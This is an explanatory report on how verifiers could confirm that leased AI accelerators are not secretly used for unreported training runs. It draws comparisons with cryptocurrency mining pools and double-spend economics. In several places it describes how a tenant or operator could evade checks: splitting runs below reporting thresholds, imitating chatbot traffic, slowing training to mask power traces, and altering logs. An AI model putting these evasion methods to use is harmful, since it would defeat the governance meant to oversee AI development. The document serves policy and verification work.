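# Verifying that rented AI compute is not covertly used for unreported training runs

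## Renting AI compute and what counts as covert redirection

Verification of rented AI compute means checking that leased accelerators, the chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, do the work their users have declared. Many AI companies run their models on machines they do not own. A company may lease tens of thousands of accelerators for a few months, load its own software onto them and tell the owner little about it. The same chips can answer a chatbot's users or train a new model, and the two uses look much alike from the outside. This makes rules about training harder to enforce, whether they are a cloud provider's conditions of use, a regulator's requirement to report large training runs, or an agreement between rival governments to limit such runs.

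Each of these situations involves three roles. The tenant rents accelerators and chooses what runs on them. The operator physically controls the machines and is usually the cloud provider or data centre owner. The verifier wants assurance about how the machines are used. A provider can fill this role when checking its own tenant, but the verifier has to be a regulator or a foreign state if the operator is under suspicion.

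### Who controls what in a rented machine

Cloud contracts differ mainly in how much of the machine the customer controls. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards institute, describes three service models that still apply. Under "infrastructure as a service", the customer chooses the operating system and runs arbitrary software, while the provider controls the underlying hardware. Under "platform as a service", the customer deploys applications but does not control the operating system. Under "software as a service", the customer uses the provider's application and can change a few settings at most.

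Large AI tenants mostly want infrastructure, which providers sell with or without a hypervisor. A hypervisor is a layer of software beneath the tenant's operating system that presents physical hardware as one or more virtual machines. It keeps tenants apart and lets the provider take measurements from inside the server. A "bare metal" rental has no hypervisor, and the tenant is responsible for all the software on the server. Even then, the provider keeps control of its network (Heim et al., 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*).

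Lambda, an American cloud company, is a current example of that division. Its bare-metal tenants get direct access to the processor, memory, accelerators, disk and the security chip that supports attestation (signed statements about what software the machine started with). Lambda keeps two components for itself. The data processing unit is a small separate computer that handles the server's networking and storage, and the tenant's operating system cannot reach it. The baseboard management controller monitors the health of the hardware and controls how it boots. The documentation for *Nimbus*, the software that competing provider CoreWeave runs on its own data processing units, describes a similar split. CoreWeave uses those units to set each machine's network membership and manage firmware upgrades. It also continues to monitor machines after delivering them to customers.

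A customer who rents a whole machine may still be using it through the operator's virtualisation layer. According to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of accelerator clouds, nearly all CoreWeave customers take whole machines, so CoreWeave does not need virtualisation to divide them. Its rivals Nebius and Crusoe do not divide their machines either, but they keep a virtualisation layer for other benefits. A verifier therefore learns more by asking which layers the operator still runs than by asking how many machines the tenant rented. A request for bare metal, meaning no layer between the customer and the hardware, is not suspicious in itself. Lambda lists companies that run inference on sensitive data among the customers who want it, and an honest chatbot company fits that description.

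Tenants have much less room to cheat on managed services, because when the provider's own software serves the model or starts the training job, the provider knows what kind of work it is running. Cheating is harder to detect on rented infrastructure, where providers by design do not normally inspect a customer's code or data, so they have to infer the kind of work from its outward effects.

### Training, inference and the cost of a run

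An AI model consists largely of numerical weights, or parameters, and training changes them. The model processes some data (the forward pass), then the software works out how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass) and adjusts the weights. Inference runs only the forward pass, on a finished model, to produce outputs. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller dataset. It changes the weights, so it counts as training even when its compute use is closer to that of a busy day of inference. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs and then learns from them, combines inference and training.

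The usual unit for this work is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one multiplication or one addition. For each token (a word or fragment of a word), a forward pass uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, a ratio that Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat as a physical constraint on anybody who tries to hide training. That adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6. With N parameters and D training tokens, the compute C of a training run is then

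C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should include only the active ones. Within those limits, it is good enough for estimating the size of a training run. Training a model with one trillion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. Serving the same model takes only 2N FLOP per token, so the same amount of compute would produce about 50 trillion tokens of chatbot traffic.

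### A 90-day lease of 32,000 accelerators

Suppose that a tenant leases a large cluster for 90 days and declares that it will serve a chatbot. How large must the cluster be before it could instead hold a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which a US reporting rule applied until January 2025? Take accelerators of the class of Nvidia's H100, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
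- 90 days is 2,160 hours, and 69 million ÷ 2,160 ≈ 32,000 chips.

The least certain part of this arithmetic is the useful speed of a chip. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second for dense 16-bit arithmetic, so reaching 4 × 10^14 requires the tenant to keep the chips about 40 per cent utilised. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same run would need around 60,000 H100s over the same 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, which implies only about 2.1 × 10^14 useful operations per second from each chip. Lower utilisation explains a small part of the gap (at 34 per cent of Nvidia's rating, 38,000 chips would be enough), and the rest must come from a lower assumed peak or some other allowance. The estimate of 32,000 is therefore best treated as right to within a factor of two. Newer, faster accelerators would reduce the number needed.

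A lease of this size shows only that the run was possible. Heim and colleagues describe the chips a customer rents, multiplied by the time it has them, as a "compute budget" that the customer can use for a single training run, several smaller ones or deployment. The tenant in the example would have to use all of it for training to reach 10^26 FLOP. If it gives half the capacity to real users to make its chatbot convincing, the hidden run shrinks to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

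### What covert redirection includes

Covert redirection means using accelerators for work other than the work declared and concealing that use from the verifier. A tenant that changes its plans in the second month and tells the provider has redirected its accelerators, but not covertly. A company that keeps a training run secret from its competitors has not redirected its accelerators if it declared the cluster for training.

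In the simplest case of covert redirection, a tenant tells its provider it is serving a chatbot but trains a new model on the leased chips. Here the provider is the verifier.

If the provider knows about the training, or does the training itself, and reports the cluster to a regulator as chatbot serving, then the provider is the one redirecting compute. The definition applies even if there is no tenant, or if the tenant was honest with the provider, because it depends on what was declared to the verifier. If the provider instead passed on a tenant's lie in good faith, the tenant is the one cheating. Telling these situations apart afterwards can be hard. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest giving cloud providers and host governments a duty to report violations, since they should notice one on their own machines or territory before an international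 verifier does. A failure to report would then count as a sign of complicity.

Fine-tuning on a lease sold for inference is a harder case. Adapting the one-trillion-parameter model above on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which the 32,000 chips could finish in about 80 minutes. If the tenant declared that it would only serve models and hides the fine-tuning, this is covert redirection. But it uses only 0.06 per cent of the leased compute, and hardly any verification method could be expected to find it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) leaves fine-tuning and other small-scale training out of its proposed monitoring system, while granting that they can do substantial harm. Baker and colleagues likewise cover only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because policing smaller jobs would need more precise methods and might extend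 to consumer hardware. A provider can avoid much of the trouble with a declaration that allows serving plus fine-tuning up to a stated number of FLOP. This gives an honest tenant room for ordinary work, and any dispute would then be about how much fine-tuning took place rather than how to read the declaration.

A secret training run that falls below every reporting threshold is still covert redirection if the lease was declared for serving, though it may breach only the contract. If the lease was declared for training, or nobody asked its purpose, the run is ordinary commercial secrecy. Whether the declaration was true doesn't depend on the thresholds, which only determine whether the law covers a run. A tenant may also split a larger run into small ones to keep each below the thresholds, a practice known as compute structuring. If the tenant declares each part as a separate project, the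 declarations are false and the parts count as covert redirection, however small they are.

### A cheating tenant and a cheating operator

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of evader, the cloud tenant and the hardware operator, by what each controls. The cloud tenant controls the software it runs, but not the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. The hardware operator controls the full software stack and the scheduling of work, and tries to hide training from an outside regulator.

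The description of the tenant fits a virtual machine better than bare metal, where the tenant runs the operating system. Heim and colleagues therefore rate an accelerator's core and memory utilisation as difficult for providers to collect from bare-metal customers. The provider can still use information it collects outside the tenant's control. It knows which hardware the tenant ordered and for how many hours, facts that Heim and colleagues judge highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. It can also record power draw and the traffic between servers. A tenant could change both to make training look like something else, but this would probably make the training substantially less efficient.

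The same evidence is weaker against the operator, because the operator writes the billing records that a tenant cannot touch. The operator can also change a power trace without changing the computation, whereas a tenant that wants its trace to resemble chatbot traffic has to change the computation and run it more slowly. A regulator that receives a provider's complete, orderly logs may therefore have good evidence about the tenant and almost none about the provider.

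Rahman and Tajdari state that a regulator could rely on chip readings from such an operator only if the hardware prevented the operator from switching off or altering the readings, and from feeding invented ones into the regulator's system. Software cannot provide this protection, because the operator controls the software. They also argue that disguises built for one kind of evader carry over reasonably well to the other, since a backward pass consumes energy no matter who owns the machine. This seems right about the physics, but it helps a regulator only if the readings arrive unaltered.

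Many AI developers run their own data centres, so the tenant and the operator are the same company. Heim and colleagues warn that this weakens or removes the independent check a cloud provider might offer, and they suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by the regulator instead. A tenant and a provider who collude present the verifier with the same problem, because together they have all the powers of an operator.

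Shavit borrows the term "covert adversary" for a party that would gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A good chance of detection may be enough to deter such a party, which makes the verifier's task a little easier. How high that chance must be depends on who is cheating. A company faces civil and criminal penalties at home, while a state under an international agreement may value the forbidden model more and fear the consequences less. Shavit asks that a system hold up even against government hackers.

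### The two claims a verifier must establish

Suppose the tenant of the 32,000 chips gives the verifier a full declaration of the models it ran, the traffic they served and the machines they used. The verifier has to establish that the declaration is accurate, meaning that the listed work took place as described, and complete, meaning that the accelerators did no other substantial work. Baker and colleagues divide verification in the same way, but also include a search for hidden data centres. That search matters less for a lease, because the verifier already knows which machines to check.

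Accuracy is easier to test than completeness. To test accuracy, the verifier can pick an item from the tenant's declaration, ask for the records behind it and check whether they support it. This does not work for completeness, because a tenant with a hidden training run will leave it out, and every entry that remains may be true. The verifier has to argue indirectly, by comparing how much work the machines could have done with how much the declared work accounts for. Shavit takes this approach when he proposes to show that a forbidden run did not happen partly by proving which other runs did.

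Baker and colleagues do not rank the claims by difficulty, though they note that a verifier can skip some of the work if it needs only positive claims about how compute was used. They also observe that a rational cheater will target the part of the scheme least likely to catch it, so the scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part. For example, excellent checks on declared chatbot traffic are of little use if the tenant can leave a training run undeclared.

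The indirect argument also has a margin of error, which is large in absolute terms on a lease of this size. If the verifier can explain 95 per cent of the capacity in the example, the remaining 5 per cent is about 3.5 million chip-hours, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP. By the 6ND estimate, that is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on some 12 trillion tokens. It is a twentieth of the 10^26 FLOP run that the verifier wants to rule out, so the gap may be tolerable for a single lease, but twenty leases with the same gap would leave room for the entire run.

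## Mining chips, AI accelerators and the cost of changing their use

Cryptocurrency miners also rent computing power to strangers, but the completeness problem is much smaller in mining. A mining pool, which combines the work of many miners and divides the earnings, can estimate how much of a machine's capacity is missing from the results it receives, because a mining chip does only one calculation and its results prove how much of that calculation it did. Neither is true of AI accelerators, so AI leases are much harder to verify.

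### What a mining chip can and cannot do

Bitcoin records payments in blocks, and miners compete for the right to add the next one. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024), an economic study of how cryptocurrencies pay for their security, describes the contest as a brute-force search for a lucky string. A miner combines the data of its proposed block with an arbitrary string and runs the result through SHA-256, a hash function that turns data of any length into a short string that looks random. If the output doesn't begin with enough zeros, the miner changes the arbitrary string and tries again. A block from January 2024 had a hash with 19 leading zeros, which a random attempt achieves about once in 75 billion trillion tries. Once a miner finds a string that works, anyone can check it almost instantly.

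Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) with SHA-256 built into their wiring have dominated Bitcoin mining since 2013. Budish estimates that all of Amazon Web Services would provide only about 0.05 per cent of Bitcoin's hash rate, the number of hashes that miners compute per second. Amazon's equipment was worth about five times as much as all the Bitcoin mining machines, but he assumes that the mining chips are at least 10,000 times more cost-effective at hashing. If the factor were 1,000, Amazon's share would still be only about 0.5 per cent.

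The owner of a mining ASIC can switch pools or mine another coin that uses the same hash function. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) reports that in February 2020 one of the larger Bitcoin pools could have moved to a smaller coin, Bitcoin Cash, without significant modification, bringing more than three times that coin's entire hash rate. But no mining ASIC can train a model. SHA-256 consists of additions, bit shifts and logical operations on 32-bit numbers, so a chip that computes only SHA-256 has no circuits for multiplying matrices, no room for a model's weights and no way to load a different program.

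### Accelerators ranked by redirectability

An accelerator is programmable, and training and inference use the same parts of it. Take one layer of a model, with inputs X and weights W. Inference computes

Y = XW.

Training also computes XW, then uses the error signal E from the next layer in two more matrix multiplications: EWᵀ, which passes the error to the previous layer, and XᵀE, which is used to adjust the weights. Each of the three takes the same number of operations, so the backward pass takes twice as many as the forward pass. All three run on the same circuits, so a tenant who wants to switch from serving to training only has to load different software.

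Chips differ in redirectability, meaning how easily their user can switch them to another task and how much performance is lost in the switch. Mining ASICs are the least redirectable. Chips built around a single AI model are slightly more so. One example is Taalas' HC1, which has the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fixed in its circuitry. It runs that model very fast but cannot train it, because the weights cannot be changed.

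Groq's LPU, a programmable inference chip, gets its speed by keeping weights in fast on-chip memory, but the first generation has only about 230 megabytes of it, against 80 gigabytes of slower memory on an H100. This is a serious obstacle to training, which has to store gradients and the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, typically about 16 bytes per parameter in total. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 1.1 terabytes, the memory of 14 H100s or nearly 4,900 Groq chips, before counting the intermediate results that training also has to keep. Groq's software doesn't support training either. A determined tenant could perhaps write its own, but the chips would still be among the worst available hardware for training.

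Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) are much more flexible. Google promoted Ironwood, its seventh generation, as a chip for inference, but customers can also train large models on it, so marketing is a poor guide to whether a chip could be used for training. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the most flexible. Nvidia's H100, B200 and B300 run almost any program that splits into parallel parts, including scientific simulations and the mining of some coins. This is why Nvidia once slowed mining on its graphics cards and why intruders sometimes mine on other people's cloud machines. Despite this difference in flexibility, both TPUs and GPUs can switch freely between inference and training, so they belong in the same class for verifying an AI lease.

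The 32,000 chips in the example would also need a fast network, because they would have to exchange results constantly during a single training run. A chatbot can run on many small groups of chips that hardly communicate with each other. A cluster with slow links between its servers is therefore harder to redirect to training than the chips themselves. But a request for the fastest network is only weak evidence that someone intends to train a model, because the largest models also need fast links between servers to serve users.

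### How a pool counts work

A single miner might wait years to find a block, so most miners join a pool and take a regular cut of its earnings. The pool needs to know how much each of them contributed. It therefore asks them to send in near misses, called shares: hashes that fall short of Bitcoin's requirement but meet an easier one that the pool sets. A share of difficulty 1 takes 2³² hashes on average, or about 4.3 billion, and one of difficulty D takes D times as many. A machine that computes H hashes per second therefore produces a share on average every

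T = D × 2³² ÷ H seconds.

At 100 trillion hashes per second and a share difficulty of 100,000, this comes to 4.3 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10¹⁴, or about 4.3 seconds.

The pool can also use the formula to estimate the hash rate from the number of shares it receives. The machine above should send about 838 shares an hour. Random variation typically changes the count by about 29 in either direction (the square root of the expected number, as for any count of independent random events). If the owner diverts a tenth of the machine's capacity, the pool receives about 84 fewer shares an hour, which is already hard to attribute to chance. Over a day, the shortfall is about 2,000 shares out of 20,000, or about 14 times the normal variation in a daily count.

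The owner cannot fill the gap with shares from elsewhere. The hash covers all the data in the block, including who receives the reward, so work done for one pool does not count for another. The owner also cannot invent shares, because the pool checks each one. However, the pool must know how fast the machine should be for the method to work, and a missing share shows only that the machine did not do the work. It may have been mining for someone else or switched off.

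An outsider who cannot see a miner's shares can still estimate its hash rate by counting the blocks it finishes. In 2025 a mining project called Qubic claimed to control 51 per cent of the mining of Monero, a coin whose hash function suits ordinary processors. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) compared the blocks attributable to Qubic with all the blocks observed, and estimated that Qubic mined 23.38 per cent on average and never reached 51 per cent in any day or week. Block counts give a coarser estimate than a pool could make, but they were enough to test a public claim about computing power without access to the machines.

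Ordinary AI output can't be checked this way. A chatbot's answer doesn't show how many operations went into it, since a small model may produce much the same text as a large one with far fewer. Nor does a low number of answers prove that the chips are doing other work. Mining machines normally run at full speed all day, whereas a legitimate chatbot's traffic rises and falls with its users, and its owner keeps spare capacity for the peaks. If the tenant in the example served only half the traffic that its 32,000 chips could handle, it might be training a model on the rest, or it might have overestimated demand. Some researchers are trying to build "proof of useful work", which would let the output of other kinds of computation prove that the work was done, as it does in mining, but commercial AI services do not use it.

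### Why buyers pay for general hardware

Verification would be much easier if leased chips could only do inference, but commercial buyers have several reasons to prefer chips that can do more.

AI models change within the life of a chip. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and it can run models that nobody had designed at the time. A chip designed in 2020 to run only the image-recognition networks then in use could not have met most of the demand that followed. Buyers also disagree about how long a chip will stay useful. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, describes a dispute between companies that assume a useful life of about three years for Nvidia's accelerators and companies that assume a longer one.

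General-purpose chips also keep their value for the next user. An analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, found that A100s cost more to rent in autumn 2026 than at the start of the year. Rents for every GPU it tracked were 9 to 143 per cent higher than they would be if the chip lost value evenly over six years. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and the figures come from a period of severe shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise in rents to a surge in demand for Anthropic's Claude, to popular open models and to the capital raised by AI companies. The figures therefore show that old general-purpose chips can find new users when demand is strong, but not how much of their price is due to their range of uses. By comparison, Budish discounts mining ASICs at 50 per cent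 a year, because they lose value quickly and mining is risky.

A third reason is option value, the benefit of being able to decide later. Suppose a company plans to use its chips for four years, but a change in model design would make a specialised chip useless after one. The specialised chip is then the better purchase only if it does the work at less than a quarter of the hardware cost. If the company were sure that its model would stay the same for all four years, any saving would be enough. Specialised chips therefore make most sense for companies with a large, steady volume of one kind of work, and least for a cloud provider that does not know who its next tenant will be.

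The gain from specialisation is also smaller in AI than in mining. Budish's factor of 10,000 compares mining ASICs with general-purpose computers that run the hash function in software. An AI accelerator is already a specialised chip, with most of its arithmetic capacity in circuits for matrix multiplication. If it reaches 40 per cent of its rated speed, as in the running example, perfect use of the same circuits would make it only 2.5 times faster. Inference chips can gain more than this when memory is the bottleneck, because a GPU generating text one token at a time is often idle while it loads weights from memory. But an inference chip would need a far larger advantage to displace general accelerators as completely as ASICs displaced ordinary computers in Bitcoin mining.

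An honest chatbot company has good commercial reasons to rent GPUs, so a verifier cannot treat that choice as a sign that the company intends to train. A provider could reduce the number of leases that need close checking by charging less for chips that are poor at training, but the tenants with the most to hide would be the least likely to accept the offer.

### What diversion costs on a 90-day lease

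The lease in the example comes to 69 million chip-hours. The price of an H100-hour varies widely with the seller and the length of the contract. SemiAnalysis' index, which combines cloud prices with surveys of contracts, stands at $2.82, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The same page lists a contract range of $2.10 to $2.70 for April 2026, when on-demand H100s had sold out. Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Amazon charges $5.97 for blocks of capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to the updated edition of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

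| Basis | Price per H100-hour | Cost of the 90-day lease |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, April 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.10–2.70 | $145–187 million |
| Composite index (SemiAnalysis) | $2.82 | $195 million |
| Nebius, on demand (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 | $311 million |
| Amazon, reserved blocks (IntuitionLabs) | $5.97 | $413 million |

A tenant of this size would negotiate a contract rather than pay list prices, so $200 million is a reasonable working figure, though it could easily be off by a third. Prices have moved fast in 2026, and the firms that track them disagree about how far. Silicon Data's figures, reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?*, show the H100 rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. Ornn Data, Andreessen Horowitz's source, shows a 35 per cent rise by autumn. The firms disagree much more about the newer B200, for which Silicon Data shows a rise from just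 under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, while Ornn Data shows a rise of 120 per cent. Their figures cover different months, but the difference in timing is probably too small to explain this gap.

Using newer chips changes the number of chips needed more than the rental cost. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.25 times the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so about 14,000 B200s could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days at the same utilisation. Renting them for that long would cost between $170 million and $180 million at Silicon Data's August prices.

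A tenant that wants a new model pays the same $200 million for compute whether it trains openly or in secret, so that sum is not a cost of diversion. If it trains in secret on a lease declared for serving a chatbot, it also gives up whatever the chatbot would have earned. Secrecy is expensive only if the tenant has to disguise the work. A disguise that slows training by a fifth increases the chip-hours needed by a quarter, which adds about $50 million. Giving half the chips to real users costs more, because the tenant must rent twice as many chips to keep the run at full size, though the users' payments recover some of the money.

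An operator that diverts its own accelerators for 90 days forgoes about $200 million in rent, but it still has the chips afterward, slightly worn, and can lease them to the next customer. A mining ASIC, by contrast, cannot be used for AI training.

### Budish's argument about rented and owned capital

Budish's study concerns a different misuse, the double-spend, but it explains precisely when specialised hardware deters its owner from misusing it. In a double-spend, an attacker sends coins to an exchange, sells them and withdraws the money, while secretly building an alternative chain of blocks that omits the payment. Bitcoin's software accepts whichever chain contains the most work, so an attacker with more computing power than all honest miners combined can publish its own chain and get the coins back.

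The cost of such an attack depends on how much the honest miners spend. Since anyone can start mining, competition pushes their total spending towards the reward they earn, which has averaged about $250,000 per block. In Budish's base case, the cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest miners' computing power for about as long as they take to produce 14 blocks, a little over two hours. That costs about 20 block rewards (1.43 × 14), or $5 million. The attacker also collects rewards on its own chain, so the net cost may be far lower.

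This is a "flow" cost, the cost of using the equipment for a short time. If the attacker owns specialised chips and the attack destroys their value, for example because the public loses confidence in the coin, the attacker loses the "stock", the whole value of its equipment. Budish puts the value of all Bitcoin mining equipment at about $12.5 billion, roughly 2,500 times the flow cost. He suggests that this may explain why nobody has yet carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin. The explanation works only if the equipment has no other use and the attack makes it lose its value.

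Smaller coins lack this protection, because an attacker can rent the hash power and return it. Marketplaces such as NiceHash match buyers with miners who have capacity to sell. *On The Longest Chain Rule and Programmed Self-Destruction of Crypto Currencies* (2014) had already warned that an attacker could draw hash power away from other coins for a short time by paying slightly more than the market price. Moroz and colleagues give a formula for the net cost of doing so:

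net cost = (κ + Δ) × e × p.

Here p is the reward per block and e is the number of blocks the victim waits before accepting a payment. The attacker's demand drives up the rental price by a proportion κ, and news of the attack lowers the coin's price by a proportion Δ. If neither price moves, the attack is free, because the rewards cover the rent.

The attack on Ethereum Classic of 31 July 2020 shows how cheap this can be. According to Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack*, the attacker rented hash power on NiceHash at double the usual price, for about $192,000, mined in secret for 12 hours, and double-spent coins worth $5.6 million. The attacker also earned 13,000 coins in block rewards, worth about $90,000 at the same exchange rate, reducing the net cost to roughly $100,000. This is close to what the formula predicts. Paying double means κ = 1, so the net cost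 should equal the rewards if the coin's price holds.

Ethereum Classic suffered two more majority attacks that August. Budish also lists a theft of $18.6 million from Bitcoin Gold in May 2018, which Moroz and colleagues put at $17.5 million. All the attacks in both lists hit smaller coins. In February 2020 NiceHash had enough capacity on sale to match 0.5 per cent of Bitcoin's hash rate, but it regularly offered 70 times the hash rate of Expanse, a very small coin.

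This pattern fits Budish's argument but does not prove it. An attacker could not have rented enough hash power to attack Bitcoin even if its mining chips had been useful for other things, so the pattern could be due to specialised capital, a thin rental market, or both. Specialised chips also discourage an attack only if their value depends on the coin being attacked. SHA-256 chips are useless outside mining, but their value depends mainly on Bitcoin, so an owner could attack Bitcoin Cash with little fear of reducing it.

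The assumption that an attack destroys value is also doubtful. Moroz and colleagues note that Bitcoin Gold's price fell after the 2018 attack but rose after another in January 2020, and that Litecoin Cash's price stayed fairly stable after an attack in 2019. Budish himself identifies another weakness, which the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarizes. If mining rewards fall so far that owners switch off most of their machines, an attacker can use the idle ones at very little cost because the machines are already almost worthless.

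### Where the argument fails for AI

Like the Ethereum Classic attacker, a tenant who trains covertly rents the hardware and then returns it, and so has no capital at risk. Moroz and colleagues cite an argument that miners have a reason not to rent their machines to attackers, because an attack could lower the price of the coin that the machines exist to mine. A cloud provider has no comparable interest in what its tenants train, because a hidden training run doesn't reduce the value of its chips and the next customer will pay the same rent.

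An owner would therefore lose capital only through outside action, such as a court confiscating the chips. Even that would raise the owner's costs by a much smaller factor than in Budish's Bitcoin case. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report, gives one quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server and a top rent of 85,000 yuan a month. SMM warns against relying on a single quote, but at these prices the server is worth 40 months' rent, so three months of use costs 7.5 per cent of the purchase price. Confiscation would make the hidden run about 13 times as expensive for its owner, compared with a factor of 2,500 in Bitcoin. The factor is smaller mainly because a training run takes months rather than the hours needed for a double-spend.

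Penalties can be larger than the value of the hardware, of course. Budish contrasts Bitcoin with ordinary commerce, where the threat of a large fine deters fraud at little cost because the court rarely has to act. In his model, though, the court can observe perfectly whether somebody cheated. Without that assumption, a tenant that cares only about money will be deterred if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

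Suppose a secret model is worth $1 billion to the tenant after its extra costs. If the verifier would catch half of all such runs, a penalty of just over $2 billion is enough to deter the tenant. If it would catch only one in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $20 billion, which is more than most companies could pay.

The verifier could ask for a deposit in advance, so that it would not have to find and sue the tenant to collect a penalty. Budish cites estimates that collateral costs a financial institution less than 1 per cent of its value per year, because the collateral continues to earn a return. If a tenant could obtain similar terms, a $2 billion deposit would cost it less than $5 million over 90 days, or about 2.5 per cent of the rent. The verifier would still need evidence before it could keep the money.

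Ethereum has used deposits in this way since 2022, when it replaced mining with a system in which participants lock up some of the currency and vote on new blocks. If a participant signs two conflicting blocks, the signatures are cryptographic proof of the offence, and the software can destroy the deposit. If a participant stops responding, the software reduces the deposit only very slowly, since the cause may be an honest network failure. Covert training is more like the second case, because it leaves unexplained capacity rather than proof of an offence. An honest tenant may also lack good records of how it used its capacity, so a verifier that confiscated deposits on that basis would punish some innocent customers.

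Retaliation has the same problem. Moroz and colleagues show that an exchange can deter a double-spend if it is ready to rent hash power and restore the original chain. Some of the attacks on Bitcoin Gold in February 2020 looked like such counterattacks. The exchange knows when to respond because the rewritten chain is public. A state could likewise threaten to answer a rival's secret training run with one of its own, but it might learn of the run only when the finished model appeared, if at all.

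### Mining sites that become AI data centres

Several mining companies have moved into AI hosting, but mining hardware is less adaptable than this suggests. IREN, which investors now compare with AI cloud companies such as Nebius and CoreWeave, started out mining Bitcoin. A Bitcoin miner like this can reuse its land, grid connection, power contracts and staff who know how to run a large site, but it has to buy the accelerators, and usually a new network and cooling system as well. CoreWeave also began as a miner, but it mined Ethereum on GPUs, so it already owned chips that could do other work.

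The power connection is valuable because a new one takes so long to get. SMM describes data centres moving from cabinets that draw 7 to 10 kilowatts to liquid-cooled ones that draw 20, while grid connections cannot be built fast enough to keep up. At about 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the server and cooling, the 32,000 chips in the example need around 45 megawatts, which a single large mining site can supply. A verifier looking for places that could hold such a cluster should therefore include mining sites, but the sign that a site has been converted is the delivery of accelerators.

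At a site that does both mining and AI work, a verifier can check the operator's claim about how much power the mining uses. Suppose the operator attributes 50 megawatts to mining machines that use 20 joules per trillion hashes. Those machines should produce 2.5 × 10¹⁸ hashes per second, which the verifier can check against the mining pool's share records. The verifier can then subtract the 50 megawatts from the site's total and ask the operator to account for the rest. This calculation depends on the efficiency figure, so the verifier would also have to inspect the mining machines. If they really need only 15 joules per trillion hashes, they can produce the same shares on 37.5 megawatts, and the remaining 12.5 megawatts would be enough to run nearly 9,000 undeclared accelerators.

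## What cloud providers record and must report

Cloud providers already keep records on their tenants for their own purposes, such as sending bills, repairing machines and catching fraud. Heim and colleagues sort these records into five levels: the customer's identity, the hardware and hours it paid for, measurements of the cluster as a whole, measurements inside each server, and the customer's own code and data. They drew the list from providers' privacy policies and from conversations with large and small providers. Records at the later levels are more informative about what the chips are doing but harder to collect.

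### Five levels of records

Identity records include names, billing addresses, bank and tax details, login IP addresses and the devices people use. For the 90-day lease of 32,000 accelerators, they would show who signed the contract, which account paid and where the engineers appear to work, but not what the chips were used for. The tenant supplies most of this information and can falsify much of it.

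Billing records are much more reliable. They show the type and number of chips, how the network connects them and how long the tenant had them. The provider can estimate the lease's compute budget from these, but it has to assume how heavily the tenant used the chips. The figure of 10^26 FLOP for the example assumes 40 per cent utilisation. To get a firm upper limit, the provider has to assume 100 per cent, which gives 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The network plan can lower the limit for a single run. If the provider had divided the cluster into 500 unconnected groups of 64 chips, no single run inside the cluster could use more than 64 chips. The tenant can't alter any of these records, but the provider can, since it writes them.

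Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. A chatbot exchanges text with its users all day, while a training run needs little outside contact once its data has arrived. However, a tenant could easily imitate the volume of a chatbot's traffic, because text takes up very little space. If the 32,000 chips served the one-trillion-parameter model at full capacity for the whole lease, they would process about 50 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 200 terabytes, or an average of 26 megabytes per second, which a good home fibre connection could carry. Encryption and formatting would multiply the figure several times, but it would still be small for a data centre. The provider would learn more from the timing of the traffic and the number of separate users behind it.

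Across the cluster, the provider can measure power consumption and the data that servers send to each other. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep its accelerators in fairly constant use and to produce regular patterns of communication. The example cluster has 4,000 servers with eight accelerators each. If all the servers exchange data in step for weeks, they are almost certainly working on one job, whereas a chatbot normally runs as many separate copies. Power is a less precise indicator because it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations, and the provider has to calibrate it for each type of chip. An operator can edit the readings of both signals, but a tenant can disguise them only by making its training less efficient.

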